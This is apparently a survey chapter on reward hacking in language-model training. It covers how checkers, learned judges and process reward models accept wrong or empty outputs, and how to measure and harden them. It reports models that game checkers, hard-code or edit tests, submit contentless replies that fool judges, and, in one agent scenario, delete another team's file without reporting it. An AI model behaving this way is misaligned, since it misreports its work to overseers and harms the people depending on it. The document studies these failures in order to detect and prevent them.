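Such deliberate variation is easy to automate. In software engineering, fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to find those it handles badly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies this method to checkers before training begins.

Ray generates responses to a task with a known answer, altering them in specified ways. Some mention the right number early but end with a wrong one. Others give a correct answer in an unusual but valid form. Each response has a label for whether it does the intended task. Ray then runs a permissive checker and a strict one on the same responses and saves both verdicts. A response that the permissive checker accepts and the strict one rejects usually points to a specific missing test.

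The experiments covered arithmetic, short Python functions and tool calls, which are structured requests that a model sends to other software. Ray built typical bugs into the permissive checkers. The arithmetic checker took the first number it found as the answer, the tool-call checker looked only for the required fields, and the code checker accepted printed text in place of a returned value. The permissive checkers accepted 83.2% of the incorrect arithmetic responses, 86.9% of the incorrect tool calls and 55.7% of the incorrect programs, averaged over ten runs, while the strict checkers accepted no incorrect responses.

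Ray planted the bugs and designed the cases that trigger them, so the high rates are expected and don't estimate how often a real model would make these errors. The strict checkers scored 0%, but a checker that rejected everything would have done the same on the tool-call and code cases, which contained no correct responses. A smaller trial of 20 programs partly addresses this problem for the strict code checker, which accepted all 4 correct programs and rejected all 16 incorrect ones.

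Fuzzing is more useful for locating faults than for estimating rates. Ray added the strict arithmetic rules one at a time, and requiring a marked final answer reduced the number of accepted errors from 100 of 120 to 28. A rule against contradictory answers removed none of those 28, and comparing numbers exactly removed them all. For tool calls, the largest improvement came from checking the values in the request as well as the field names. The order of the rules affects these results, since the rule against contradictions might have removed many errors if Ray had added it first.

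Ray also ran 100 generated arithmetic responses through math-verify, an open-source checker. It accepted all 40 correct responses and 10 of the 60 incorrect ones. Those ten mentioned the right value in a sentence but didn't present it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on what the designers require. A stricter checker built on the algebra library SymPy rejected the ten and accepted all 40 correct responses. However, it could read only 76 of the 100 responses, while math-verify could read 90.

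A third tool, jsonschema, rejected all 80 incorrect tool calls because it could not read their format, and it never evaluated their content. A model that learned to write the expected format might get the same mistakes accepted. Reports should therefore give error rates alongside the fraction of outputs that the checker could read.

Ray then tested whether simple optimisation would find the planted bugs. One method repeatedly kept and altered the response templates that earned the most reward. In arithmetic, its final average reward from the permissive checker was 0.967, but the strict checker accepted only 0.154 of the same responses. Ray calls the difference, about 0.81, the reward-correctness gap. When the strict checker gave the reward instead, both numbers were 0.762. The gap was necessarily zero because the same checker supplied both numbers. The rise in strictly correct responses from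 0.154 to 0.762 is more informative.

In 94 of 100 trials in a separate test, two random guesses were enough to find an error that the permissive arithmetic checker accepted. However, the pool of templates already contained these errors, and the test did not involve a language model. Ray's results show that reward will select an error that is easy to find, but not whether a given model can find it.

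### Lists of names in place of rules

The toy-train study by Helff and colleagues shows commercial models using a natural blind spot in a checker. Its 1,000 tasks are split evenly into four tiers of rising difficulty. Each task asks for a minimal logical rule that separates the eastbound trains from the westbound ones. Many differently worded rules can be right, so comparing them with an answer key would reject good answers. The checker therefore tests only the labels a rule produces, which means a list of train names can also pass.

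Besides the plain lists of eastbound trains, some answers were written as rules, but these rules required a train to have one of several specifically named cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that this second form may be a sign that training encourages models to conceal the trick. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asks for a rule and the model fits its list into that form. The outputs alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

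The renaming check exposes both forms. It changes the names consistently throughout the facts and labels but leaves attributes such as "red" and "short" unchanged, and the model does not answer again.

Suppose the answer is the rule "a train with a red car goes east", and train0 is eastbound and has a red car named car0. Renaming changes train0 to t1 and car0 to c1. Train t1 keeps the eastbound label and still has a red car, so the rule still labels it correctly. The rule gives every train the same label as before, because it refers only to attributes and to which car belongs to which train, and renaming changes neither. A rule that fits the original trains therefore fits the renamed ones. An answer that lists eastbound trains by name fails, because train0 no longer refers to anything and the list doesn't include t1. Lists of named cars fail for the same reason.

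The new names should not include any of the old ones. If the check just shuffled the old names, it might swap eastbound names only with each other, and a list of eastbound trains would still be valid.

An answer that passes the original check and fails after renaming must depend on particular names, so this comparison avoids the kind of false alarms that complicated the MBPP audit. Passing both checks is less conclusive, because a model could describe each eastbound train by its attributes and join the descriptions with "or". That answer would survive renaming because it contains no names, but it is still a list and may fail on a new train. Helff and colleagues count only answers that break under renaming, so their figures may understate the problem.

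Their results for the hardest tier show how much a blind spot can distort a score. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Tasks solved with a rule that survives renaming | Tasks "solved" by naming trains or cars (of 250) | Share of accepted answers that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | under 1% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | about 35% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | about 24% |
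| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | about 96% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | about 60% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0% |

Under the original check, GPT-5 nano would have scored about 77% on these tasks and GPT-5 about 50%. Under the renaming check, GPT-5 nano scores 3% and GPT-5 scores 50%, so anyone who had used the original check to choose between them would have chosen the wrong model.

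The shortcut was much more common on difficult tasks. Of the 500 cases across all models, 459 were in the two harder tiers. GPT-5 nano produced 368 of the 500, but the pattern is as strong without it, with 128 of the remaining 132 cases in the harder tiers. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 failed to find a rule for half of the hardest tasks but took the shortcut on only one. GPT-4o failed on nearly all of them and never took it.

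More reasoning effort made GPT-5 mini better at the intended task and also more likely to exploit the checker. In the hardest tier, moving from low to high effort raised its rate of real solutions from 8% to 44% and its number of shortcuts from 0 to 59. An error rate measured at low effort could therefore greatly understate the rate for the same model at high effort. Longer training had a similar though much smaller effect. Olmo 3 32B took no shortcuts on any of the 1,000 tasks, and Olmo 3.1, which had more reinforcement learning under the same setup, took 13.

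Helff and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 for the paired training runs. Under the original check, the gap opened after about 250 steps and reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale by step 500. Running the renaming check from the start would have done no harm and would have revealed the gap halfway through.

The method also works for any task where some change to the input has a known effect on the right answer. For example, shuffling a list should not change the result of a program that finds the largest number in it. A tester can check this without knowing the largest number, and a program that has only memorised the test cases will probably fail.

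### How often current agents cheat

Agents that can edit files and run commands can go wrong in more ways than a model that only writes an answer. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives rates from the same test of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

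Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

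That agent did free up the space, so a check of free disk space would have passed it. But the tracker's percentages are not error rates for a checker, because they count all runs, including any in which an agent cheated and still failed, and leave out honest mistakes that a checker would accept. The averages also don't show how the cheating is distributed across scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, almost the same as Claude Fable 5.2, and so would a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. A developer whose task resembles that one scenario could expect the first model to cheat every time and the second only occasionally.

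Rates from different benchmarks are not interchangeable either. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier test of tool-using agents (Thaman, 2026), in which 13 frontier models exploited the graders in 0% to 22.3% of cases. Rates differ partly because benchmarks define and detect cheating differently. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an agent as cheating when it leaves the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. A language model reads the full record of each run and flags such behaviour. AISI tested this monitor on examples of cheating that people had identified, and it treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

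Language models detect cheating well compared with the alternatives, at least when it is obvious. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents problems in an environment where they could easily hard-code the test cases or edit the test files. They compared held-out tests, language-model judges and a detector of edits to test files, and verified all three by human review. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests improved detection very little. Held-out tests are still useful for measuring a checker's errors, because they can also catch a program that is wrong by accident, which a judge looking for cheating is not meant to flag.

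An agent's cheating rate also depends on its instructions and on what it sees its teammates do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated when the record showed that the checker had accepted the teammate's cheat. Developers who plan to run agents in teams with a shared record of submissions therefore need to measure cheating in that setting, because testing agents alone could miss most of it.

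## Measuring learned judges and filter models

Developers can't write a unit test for whether medical advice is helpful or a reply is harmful. For the many tasks like these, which have no test suite or answer key, they use another model as the checker. The checker may be a filter model or a judge, which is a language model that reads a response and gives a verdict. Even when the checker's weights are frozen, its errors are harder to measure than a test suite's.

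An engineer can read a test suite and notice that no test uses a negative number. A judge has no such written specification, because its rule is spread across billions of weights. The prompt lists what to check, but doesn't guarantee that the judge will check it.

The error rate also depends on what the component writes. Sort the component's wrong outputs into kinds, and let s_k be the share that belongs to kind k and a_k the fraction of that kind that the judge accepts. The false-positive rate is then

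FPR = Σ s_k × a_k

Freezing the judge fixes every a_k, but training the model changes the share of each kind of wrong output. Suppose a judge accepts 5% of ordinary wrong answers and 90% of replies that contain no answer. If 0.1% of an untrained model's wrong outputs contain no answer, the judge's false-positive rate on a random sample is about 5%. If training raises that share to 94%, the rate rises to about 85%.

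A test suite's error rate can also shift in this way, but the risk is greater with a judge because it is often least reliable on unfamiliar outputs, which an untrained model seldom writes and a sample seldom contains. More capable models can also make mistakes that are harder for a judge to catch. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

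### Judges that accept replies without content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 30,000 questions, using the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the response, and returned yes or no. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94.26% of the trained model's replies consisted only of the same short heading, one that normally introduces a solution. Nearly all the others were similar openings. The judge accepted about 90% of the model's replies.

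This judge did well by the usual measures but accepted most of the contentless replies it was tested on. Zhao and colleagues submitted ten such replies, including punctuation marks and stock openings, as answers to questions from five benchmarks, and the judge accepted 66.8% of them on average. GPT-4o accepted 14.6% and Claude 4 accepted 12.4%, although Claude 4 accepted one of the ten 57.7% of the time on MATH, a set of competition problems. The judge had scored 94.3% on VerifyBench, a benchmark for judges that compare responses with reference answers. Gupta and Joshi report that judges with at least 92% accuracy improved the models trained against them, while judges at or below 81% made them worse, so by that standard it should have been safe to use. Newer models may do better, but developers often train with small or old judges because they cost less.

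A single collapsed run doesn't show how common such collapses are. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, trained a half-billion-parameter model ten times on 500 MATH problems, with the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B as the judge. Each run produced 8,000 outputs, and they counted it as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong ones. Five of the ten runs collapsed, so a developer who tried this setup once would have had an even chance of missing the problem. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, three of ten runs collapsed. Across both sets, 88% of the accepted errors were empty outputs.

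A larger policy with 7 billion parameters exploited the same judge less. Its three runs produced 96, 164 and 191 accepted errors, all below the threshold for collapse. It could earn more of its reward by solving the problems.

Li and colleagues also searched for failures without training a policy. They used the judges' own next-word predictions to find short, natural-looking strings, then submitted each string as a complete response. For 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, more than 90% of the questions had at least one string that fooled the judge, although the median string worked on only about 30% of the questions. These results are a worst case, because a policy wouldn't necessarily write those strings, and they worked less often when added to the end of a real but wrong solution.

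The search could also overstate a judge's safety. One specialised judge, general-verifier, accepted the strings on fewer than 4% of questions in every dataset, but when it supplied the reward, all five training runs collapsed. If a solution broke off before reaching an answer, the judge generated an answer itself and then accepted it.

### Scores for single steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which should make it harder to earn a high reward for an answer with no reasoning behind it. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, with these scores as the only reward. When the process reward model was one from the Skywork family, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%.

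Rephrasing the trained model's solutions to new problems, without changing the mathematics, reduced their average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model's average was 0.246, so training had raised the score by 0.395, and 43% of that gain (0.169) depended on wording. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but this doesn't show that the reasoning had improved, since almost all the answers were still wrong.

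A second scorer, from the Qwen family, failed differently. It looks for mistakes, and a solution's reward is the score of its worst step. Within 100 training steps, the model was answering every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence contains no mistake, so it received the full reward, and accuracy fell to zero. Tiwari and colleagues had earlier failed to raise this scorer's rewards with strings optimised for the purpose. In another test, removing the question lowered its scores by only 0.07 on average. This was a hint of the problem, because a scorer that barely uses the question is unlikely to detect that a reply doesn't answer it.

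The AIME problems were far too hard for such a small model, so it had little chance of earning reward by solving them. The collapse might be slower or rarer on easier problems.

Content filters probably have a similar weakness. An empty or evasive reply can pass a filter that checks for harm, like the safety model DeepSeek-AI used as a reward. Auditing the accepted replies for harm would not reveal the problem, so developers also need to measure how often the model still answers legitimate questions. They should repeat this measurement at each threshold they consider, because a stricter threshold blocks more harmful replies but also more acceptable ones.

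*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 checkers for robots and finds three ways of validating them: comparing their verdicts with human labels, searching for inputs they score wrongly, and examining the policy trained against them. The judges above show why one method is not enough. Qwen2.5-72B did well on labelled responses, and both general-verifier and the Qwen scorer held up when searched for such inputs, but training against them revealed flaws in all three. It is therefore worth doing several short training runs, with a reference check alongside the judge, before a long one.

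### Weak and strong judges with a rubric

For open-ended questions, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each question. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. In each field they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. As a reference, a panel of three frontier models marked the same criteria.

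Before training, they compared each judge with the panel's majority vote on the untrained model's answers. The percentages are shares of all criteria, so each row adds up to 100.

| Field and judge | Agreed with the panel | Credited, but the panel rejected | Rejected, but the panel credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Medicine, strong | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Science, weak | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
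| Science, strong | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the last check. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. Under weak judges, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise under the weak medical judge.

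The 65% is the unearned share of new credits, not of the whole reward. That share could also rise somewhat without adaptation, because the judge's random mistakes make up more of the new credits when real improvement slows. But in both fields the judge's score kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, which random mistakes would not cause. Performance on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, also peaked at step 200 under the weak judge and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

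Training did not lead to new kinds of error. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit and found three kinds in similar proportions. The judge credited a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them, credited a claim that the response merely implied, or accepted something on the right topic that wasn't the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and changed little during training. An audit before training could therefore have identified the kinds of error but not how many there would be.

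### What a better judge does not repair

The strong judge applied the rubrics fairly accurately, but the answers still got worse in ways the rubrics hardly measured. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the frontier panel to compare the medical model trained under the strong judge with the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

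On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics help explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. It is easy to list what a good answer should mention but hard to list every way it could mislead, so a model can raise its score by adding material. As training went on, the answers became longer and contained more incorrect claims.

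Judges without a rubric may penalise long answers, which could explain part of their preference but not the greater number of incorrect claims. HealthBench can't settle the question, because its scores kept rising to the end of training under the strong judge, and its rubrics also mostly reward what an answer contains. The link between the rubrics' weights and the decline is a correlation, based on one training run per setting. Reweighting the criteria and training again would directly test whether the weights caused the decline.

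Overall quality declined less under the strong judge than under the weak one. In medicine it fell by 0.95 points rather than 2.26, and in science by 0.31 rather than 1.65. Preventing the remaining decline would require changing the rubric, because a more accurate judge would only apply the same criteria more faithfully.

### Leaving less for the judge to decide

Gaia2 (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for agents that use simulated phone apps. Its checker compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with an action that a person specified in advance. Code checks the order, timing and exact details, such as ID numbers, while a language model judges only flexible content, such as the wording of a message.

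On 450 hand-labelled runs, 99% of the runs that this checker accepted were correct, compared with 53% for a language model judging alone. But an agent overwhelmed the judge by putting complex strings into the text being judged, and the judge then accepted actions it should have rejected. Froger and colleagues stopped the exploit by adding a check on the style of the text. The exploit depended on text that an ordinary agent would have no reason to write, so the high accuracy on labelled runs did not predict it.

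Removing the question from the judge's prompt can also reduce false acceptances. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. Without the question, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of contentless replies fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts was less dependable, lowering the 72-billion-parameter judge's average acceptance rate for these replies from 66.8% to 50.9% but raising a smaller judge's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

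### Fine-tuning the judge on its failures

To improve the judge, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers in untidy formats, and the rest were a mixture of realistic wrong answers and the strings from their search. When they repeated the ten MATH runs, the mean number of accepted errors fell from 655 to 42, and no run collapsed. Accepted empty outputs fell from 11,594 to 74 across MATH and GSM8K, so the judge had learned more than a list of banned strings. About 12% of the outputs it accepted on MATH were still wrong. A new search against this judge tested 807 candidates, and none worked.

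Fine-tuning was less successful with Omni-Judge, a specialised mathematics judge. Training on strings from Llama models, the family it was built on, cut its false-positive rate on those strings from 99% to zero, but its rate on strings from other model families rose from 30.4% to 32.3%. Giving equal weight to nine kinds of string reduced the rate on other families' strings to 10.0%. On 3,954 further strings collected by Li and colleagues, the balanced version had a false-positive rate of about 12%, compared with 31% for the unbalanced version.

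Hardening can therefore remove the failures a developer has found while leaving others of a different kind. It can also make a judge too strict. A version of Omni-Judge trained on only five strings rejected 16.5% of correct answers. Each new version needs another search for failures and new measurements of both error rates. Updating the judge continually while the component trains would avoid relying on one hardened version, but this is joint training, which has its own problems.

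### Scores instead of written verdicts

The judges that accepted empty outputs and stock openings were generative, meaning they gave their verdicts as text. A discriminative judge outputs a number directly. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi summarise, simple patterns fooled generative judges in up to 77.9% of cases but had little effect on discriminative ones. When both kinds supplied the reward, the policy exploited only the generative judge.

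Other results make this look less like a general rule. Both process reward models in Tiwari and colleagues' experiments output scores, and training exploited both. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight single-score reward models on pairs of answers, in which one answer was sound and the other had been altered to earn undeserved reward. The models preferred the sound answer in 67.5% to 84% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. When the alteration removed expressions of uncertainty, one model preferred the sound answer only 21% of the time. Reward models that resist false positives can also reject many correct responses. Another model that Gupta and Joshi cite accepted just 2% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A developer should test a discriminative judge as thoroughly as a generative one.

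### Panels with shared errors

Using several judges can catch an output that would fool one of them, but only if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), whose study Gupta and Joshi summarise, found that nine frontier judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

A standard formula shows how this can happen. If n judges are equally accurate and every pair's errors have correlation ρ, the panel is worth

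n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. For nine judges to be worth two, ρ must be about 0.44. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.3 votes, so adding more of the same kind is nearly useless.

More sophisticated ways of weighting the judges' votes have had mixed results. In Kohli's study, this closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and truly independent judges. Another method beat majority voting on most benchmarks and neutralised two contentless replies. Neither study used its panel as a reward in training. Choosing judges with different weaknesses looks more promising than adding similar ones. For instance, the Skywork scorer usually detected when a solution belonged to a different question, while the Qwen scorer often did not.

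Shared errors also limit panels used as reference checks, including the one in the rubric study, and judges developers use to detect and penalise cheating. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write outputs that also fooled the stronger reference judge, winning 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark. Comparing the two judges' verdicts would have revealed little, so people still need to read some of the outputs that both accept.

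## Predicting whether training will find the checker's errors

An error rate measures how often a checker misjudges the outputs a component currently writes. Before a long training run, a developer also needs to know whether the wrong outputs that the checker accepts will become more common. Two checkers with the same false-positive rate can lead to opposite results, because training averages out some errors and amplifies others.

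### Errors that occur at random

The simplest faulty checker errs at random. It accepts every incorrect output with the same probability (its FPR) and rejects every correct one with the same probability (its FNR), whatever the output looks like. A correct output then earns an average reward of 1 − FNR, and an incorrect one earns FPR. The difference between them is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index, or J. It scales the learning signal because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. If a fraction c of the outputs is correct, the average reward is FPR + J × c. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a correct output has an expected advantage of J × (1 − c), and an incorrect one has −J × c. With a perfect checker, J is 1 and these advantages are 1 − c and −c. Random errors shrink both by the same factor without changing their signs. A checker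 that accepts 10% of wrong outputs and rejects 5% of correct ones has a J of 0.85, so it gives 85% of the signal that a perfect checker would.

If J is zero, correct and incorrect outputs earn the same reward on average, and if it is negative, incorrect ones earn more. Rad and colleagues (2026), whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, predict that a model learns when J is positive, drifts when it is zero and collapses when it is negative. Their code-generation results matched this prediction, but performance also depended on the type of error. At J = 0.3, a model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

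Some models tolerate a lot of random error. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, so J was 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. With half of the questions reversed, J was zero and the model learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although a J of 0.4 should at worst have slowed its learning.

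Training for longer doesn't always make up for a small J either. Many developers add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and that balance depends on J. In one set of experiments with such a penalty and a fixed training length, performance fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points with random errors, depending on the model, although other features of the setup may explain part of the loss.

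Real checkers seldom err at random. A test suite with no negative numbers accepts the same faulty program every time, and a policy can learn to write that program. J can be badly misleading when errors are systematic like this. In the digit-replacement experiment by Moya and colleagues, 30.5% of the model's outputs were correct at the start, and 39.1% were errors that the checker accepted. The checker accepted every correct output and 56% of the incorrect ones, so J was about 0.44. If the checker's errors had been random, the model should have improved at a little under half the normal speed. Instead, its share of correct outputs fell to 2.2%.

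### When accepted errors gain ground

Moya and colleagues work out when training will find the checker's errors, for an idealised kind of training in which the parameters move smoothly in whatever direction most increases the acceptance rate p. They track the share q of accepted outputs that are errors using its log-odds, z = log(p_H / p_G), where p_H is the rate of accepted errors and p_G is the rate of accepted correct outputs. z rises whenever q rises.

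Each group of outputs has a direction in parameter space that raises its log-probability fastest. Call these directions s_G for correct outputs, s_H for accepted errors and s_N for rejected outputs. Their Proposition 3.2 states that q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is the correctness-to-hack leakage. Moving in the direction s_G − s_N makes correct outputs more likely relative to rejected ones, as training is meant to do. If this also favours accepted errors over correct outputs, the leakage is positive, and learning the task spreads the errors too. If it does the opposite, the leakage is negative and limits the errors.

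The second term, the hack bias, is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so growth in that share strengthens the pressure for further growth. The log-odds change at a rate of p(1 − p) times the sum of the two terms, so the mixture changes slowly when nearly everything passes or nearly everything fails.

A growing share of errors does not yet mean that the model is getting worse at the task. The probability of a correct output is p × (1 − q), and it can rise while q rises if p rises fast enough. According to Proposition 3.1, reward goes up while correctness goes down if and only if, at some moment in training,

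p × (dq/dt) > (1 − q) × (dp/dt)

The left side is the correctness lost because a larger share of accepted outputs are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because more outputs pass.

### The simplest case

Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs: one correct, one accepted error and one rejected. The policy keeps a number for each and converts the three numbers into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides by the total. Training raises the correct output's number at a rate of p_G(1 − p) and the accepted error's at p_H(1 − p). The log-odds z is the difference between these two numbers, so

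dz/dt = (1 − p)(p_H − p_G) = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

In the general condition, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the share of errors grows only if it already exceeds one half. The checker rewards both outputs equally, so the one the policy produces more often gets more reinforcement.

The table compares two starting points at which the checker accepts 30% of outputs. The rates of change follow from the same equations.

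| | q = 1/3 | q = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct output | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Probability of the accepted error | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Rate of change of the log-odds | −0.07 | +0.07 |
| Rate of change of the correct output's probability | +0.050 | +0.018 |
| Rate of change of the accepted error's probability | +0.018 | +0.050 |

The correct output becomes more likely in both columns, but in the second the error gains faster. If the error stayed at two-thirds of accepted outputs, the probability of the correct output would start to fall only after the acceptance rate passed about 86%. Rising accuracy early in a run is therefore weak evidence that the errors are under control.

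### Features that outputs share

In a language model, an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probability of every similar answer, which moves the threshold away from one half.

Moya and colleagues show the effect in a small simulated policy that scores outputs by their features. The feature that distinguishes the two accepted groups averages −1 for correct outputs, +1 for accepted errors, and μ for rejected outputs, where the researchers can set μ. At the start of training, the leakage is −2(1 + μ) and the hack bias is 4q, so the share of errors grows if q exceeds (1 + μ)/2.

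With μ at 0.5, rejected outputs resemble the accepted errors, so moving away from them also means moving away from the errors, and the threshold rises to 75%. With μ at −0.5, rejected outputs look more like correct ones, and the threshold drops to 25%. At −1.5 it is below zero, so any amount of error will grow. In runs that started with an error share of 30%, correctness kept rising with μ at 0.5, rose and then fell at −0.5, and fell after a brief rise at −1.5. The three runs had the same checker, initial error rate and initial acceptance rate, and differed only in their rejected outputs.

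The theory is hard to use for forecasting. To estimate the threshold for a real model, a developer would need to know which accepted outputs are correct, and Moya and colleagues prove that the developer cannot determine this from the training record alone. Their language-model experiment doesn't test the threshold, because errors already made up 56% of accepted outputs in one starting model and 61% in the other. The theory also assumes exact gradients and a checker that never rejects a correct output.

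### Planted errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add several decimal numbers, a task for which an exact checker is easy to write, and added one specific fault to the checker at a time. The exact checker still scored every output but gave no reward. The table shows how often each trained model answered new problems correctly.

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
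|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing a certain word associated with programming | 0.6% | 2.0% |

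Before training, the two models scored 20.6% and 16.2%. Random errors and rejected formats mostly delayed learning, though OLMo also finished well below its clean score when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. The three kinds of exploitable error did much more harm. With the polite word, the models kept reasoning properly and added the word at the start. Soon nearly every output passed, the differences within each group disappeared, and the models stopped improving. With the programming word, the models learned to write something that looked like code and make up its result, so they lost the ability to do the sums.

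Predictions based on J would have been wrong for several of these results. Complete collapse occurred even when the false-positive rate started very low and J was therefore close to 1. In another experiment, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so J began near zero, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then made progress, though later than usual. The size of an error can also be misleading. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted wrong answers, leaving only those on one side of the right answer, the results got worse. A one-sided range seems to teach the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

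### What a trigger's effect depends on

Egashira and colleagues looked for factors they could measure before training that would distinguish plateaus from collapses, and they name two. Both concern the trigger, their term for the feature that makes the checker accept an output. The first is how often the untrained model produces the trigger. The second is the trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage an exact checker would give outputs containing it. In the earlier example of eight programs, an exact checker gave the two correct ones +1.73 and the others −0.58. A trigger found in both correct programs and one wrong one would have a conditional advantage of about +0.96, and a trigger found only in wrong programs would have −0.58.

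They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of these runs show the pattern:

| Kind of phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a number to a running total | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| Introduces the first addition | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| Announces a check of the answer | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
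| Repeats part of the instructions | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

If a phrase that tends to accompany wrong answers is common at first, it causes training to collapse. If it is rarer, it disappears, because correct outputs earn the reward without it. Phrases that accompany right answers spread with them, however common they were at first, and training then plateaus.

Gupta and Joshi combine this into a single predictor, the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. The product correctly identifies the collapse, which has the most negative value of the four. But it ranks the other three backwards, with the second-lowest product belonging to the phrase that ended with the highest reward, so the two factors are more useful separately.

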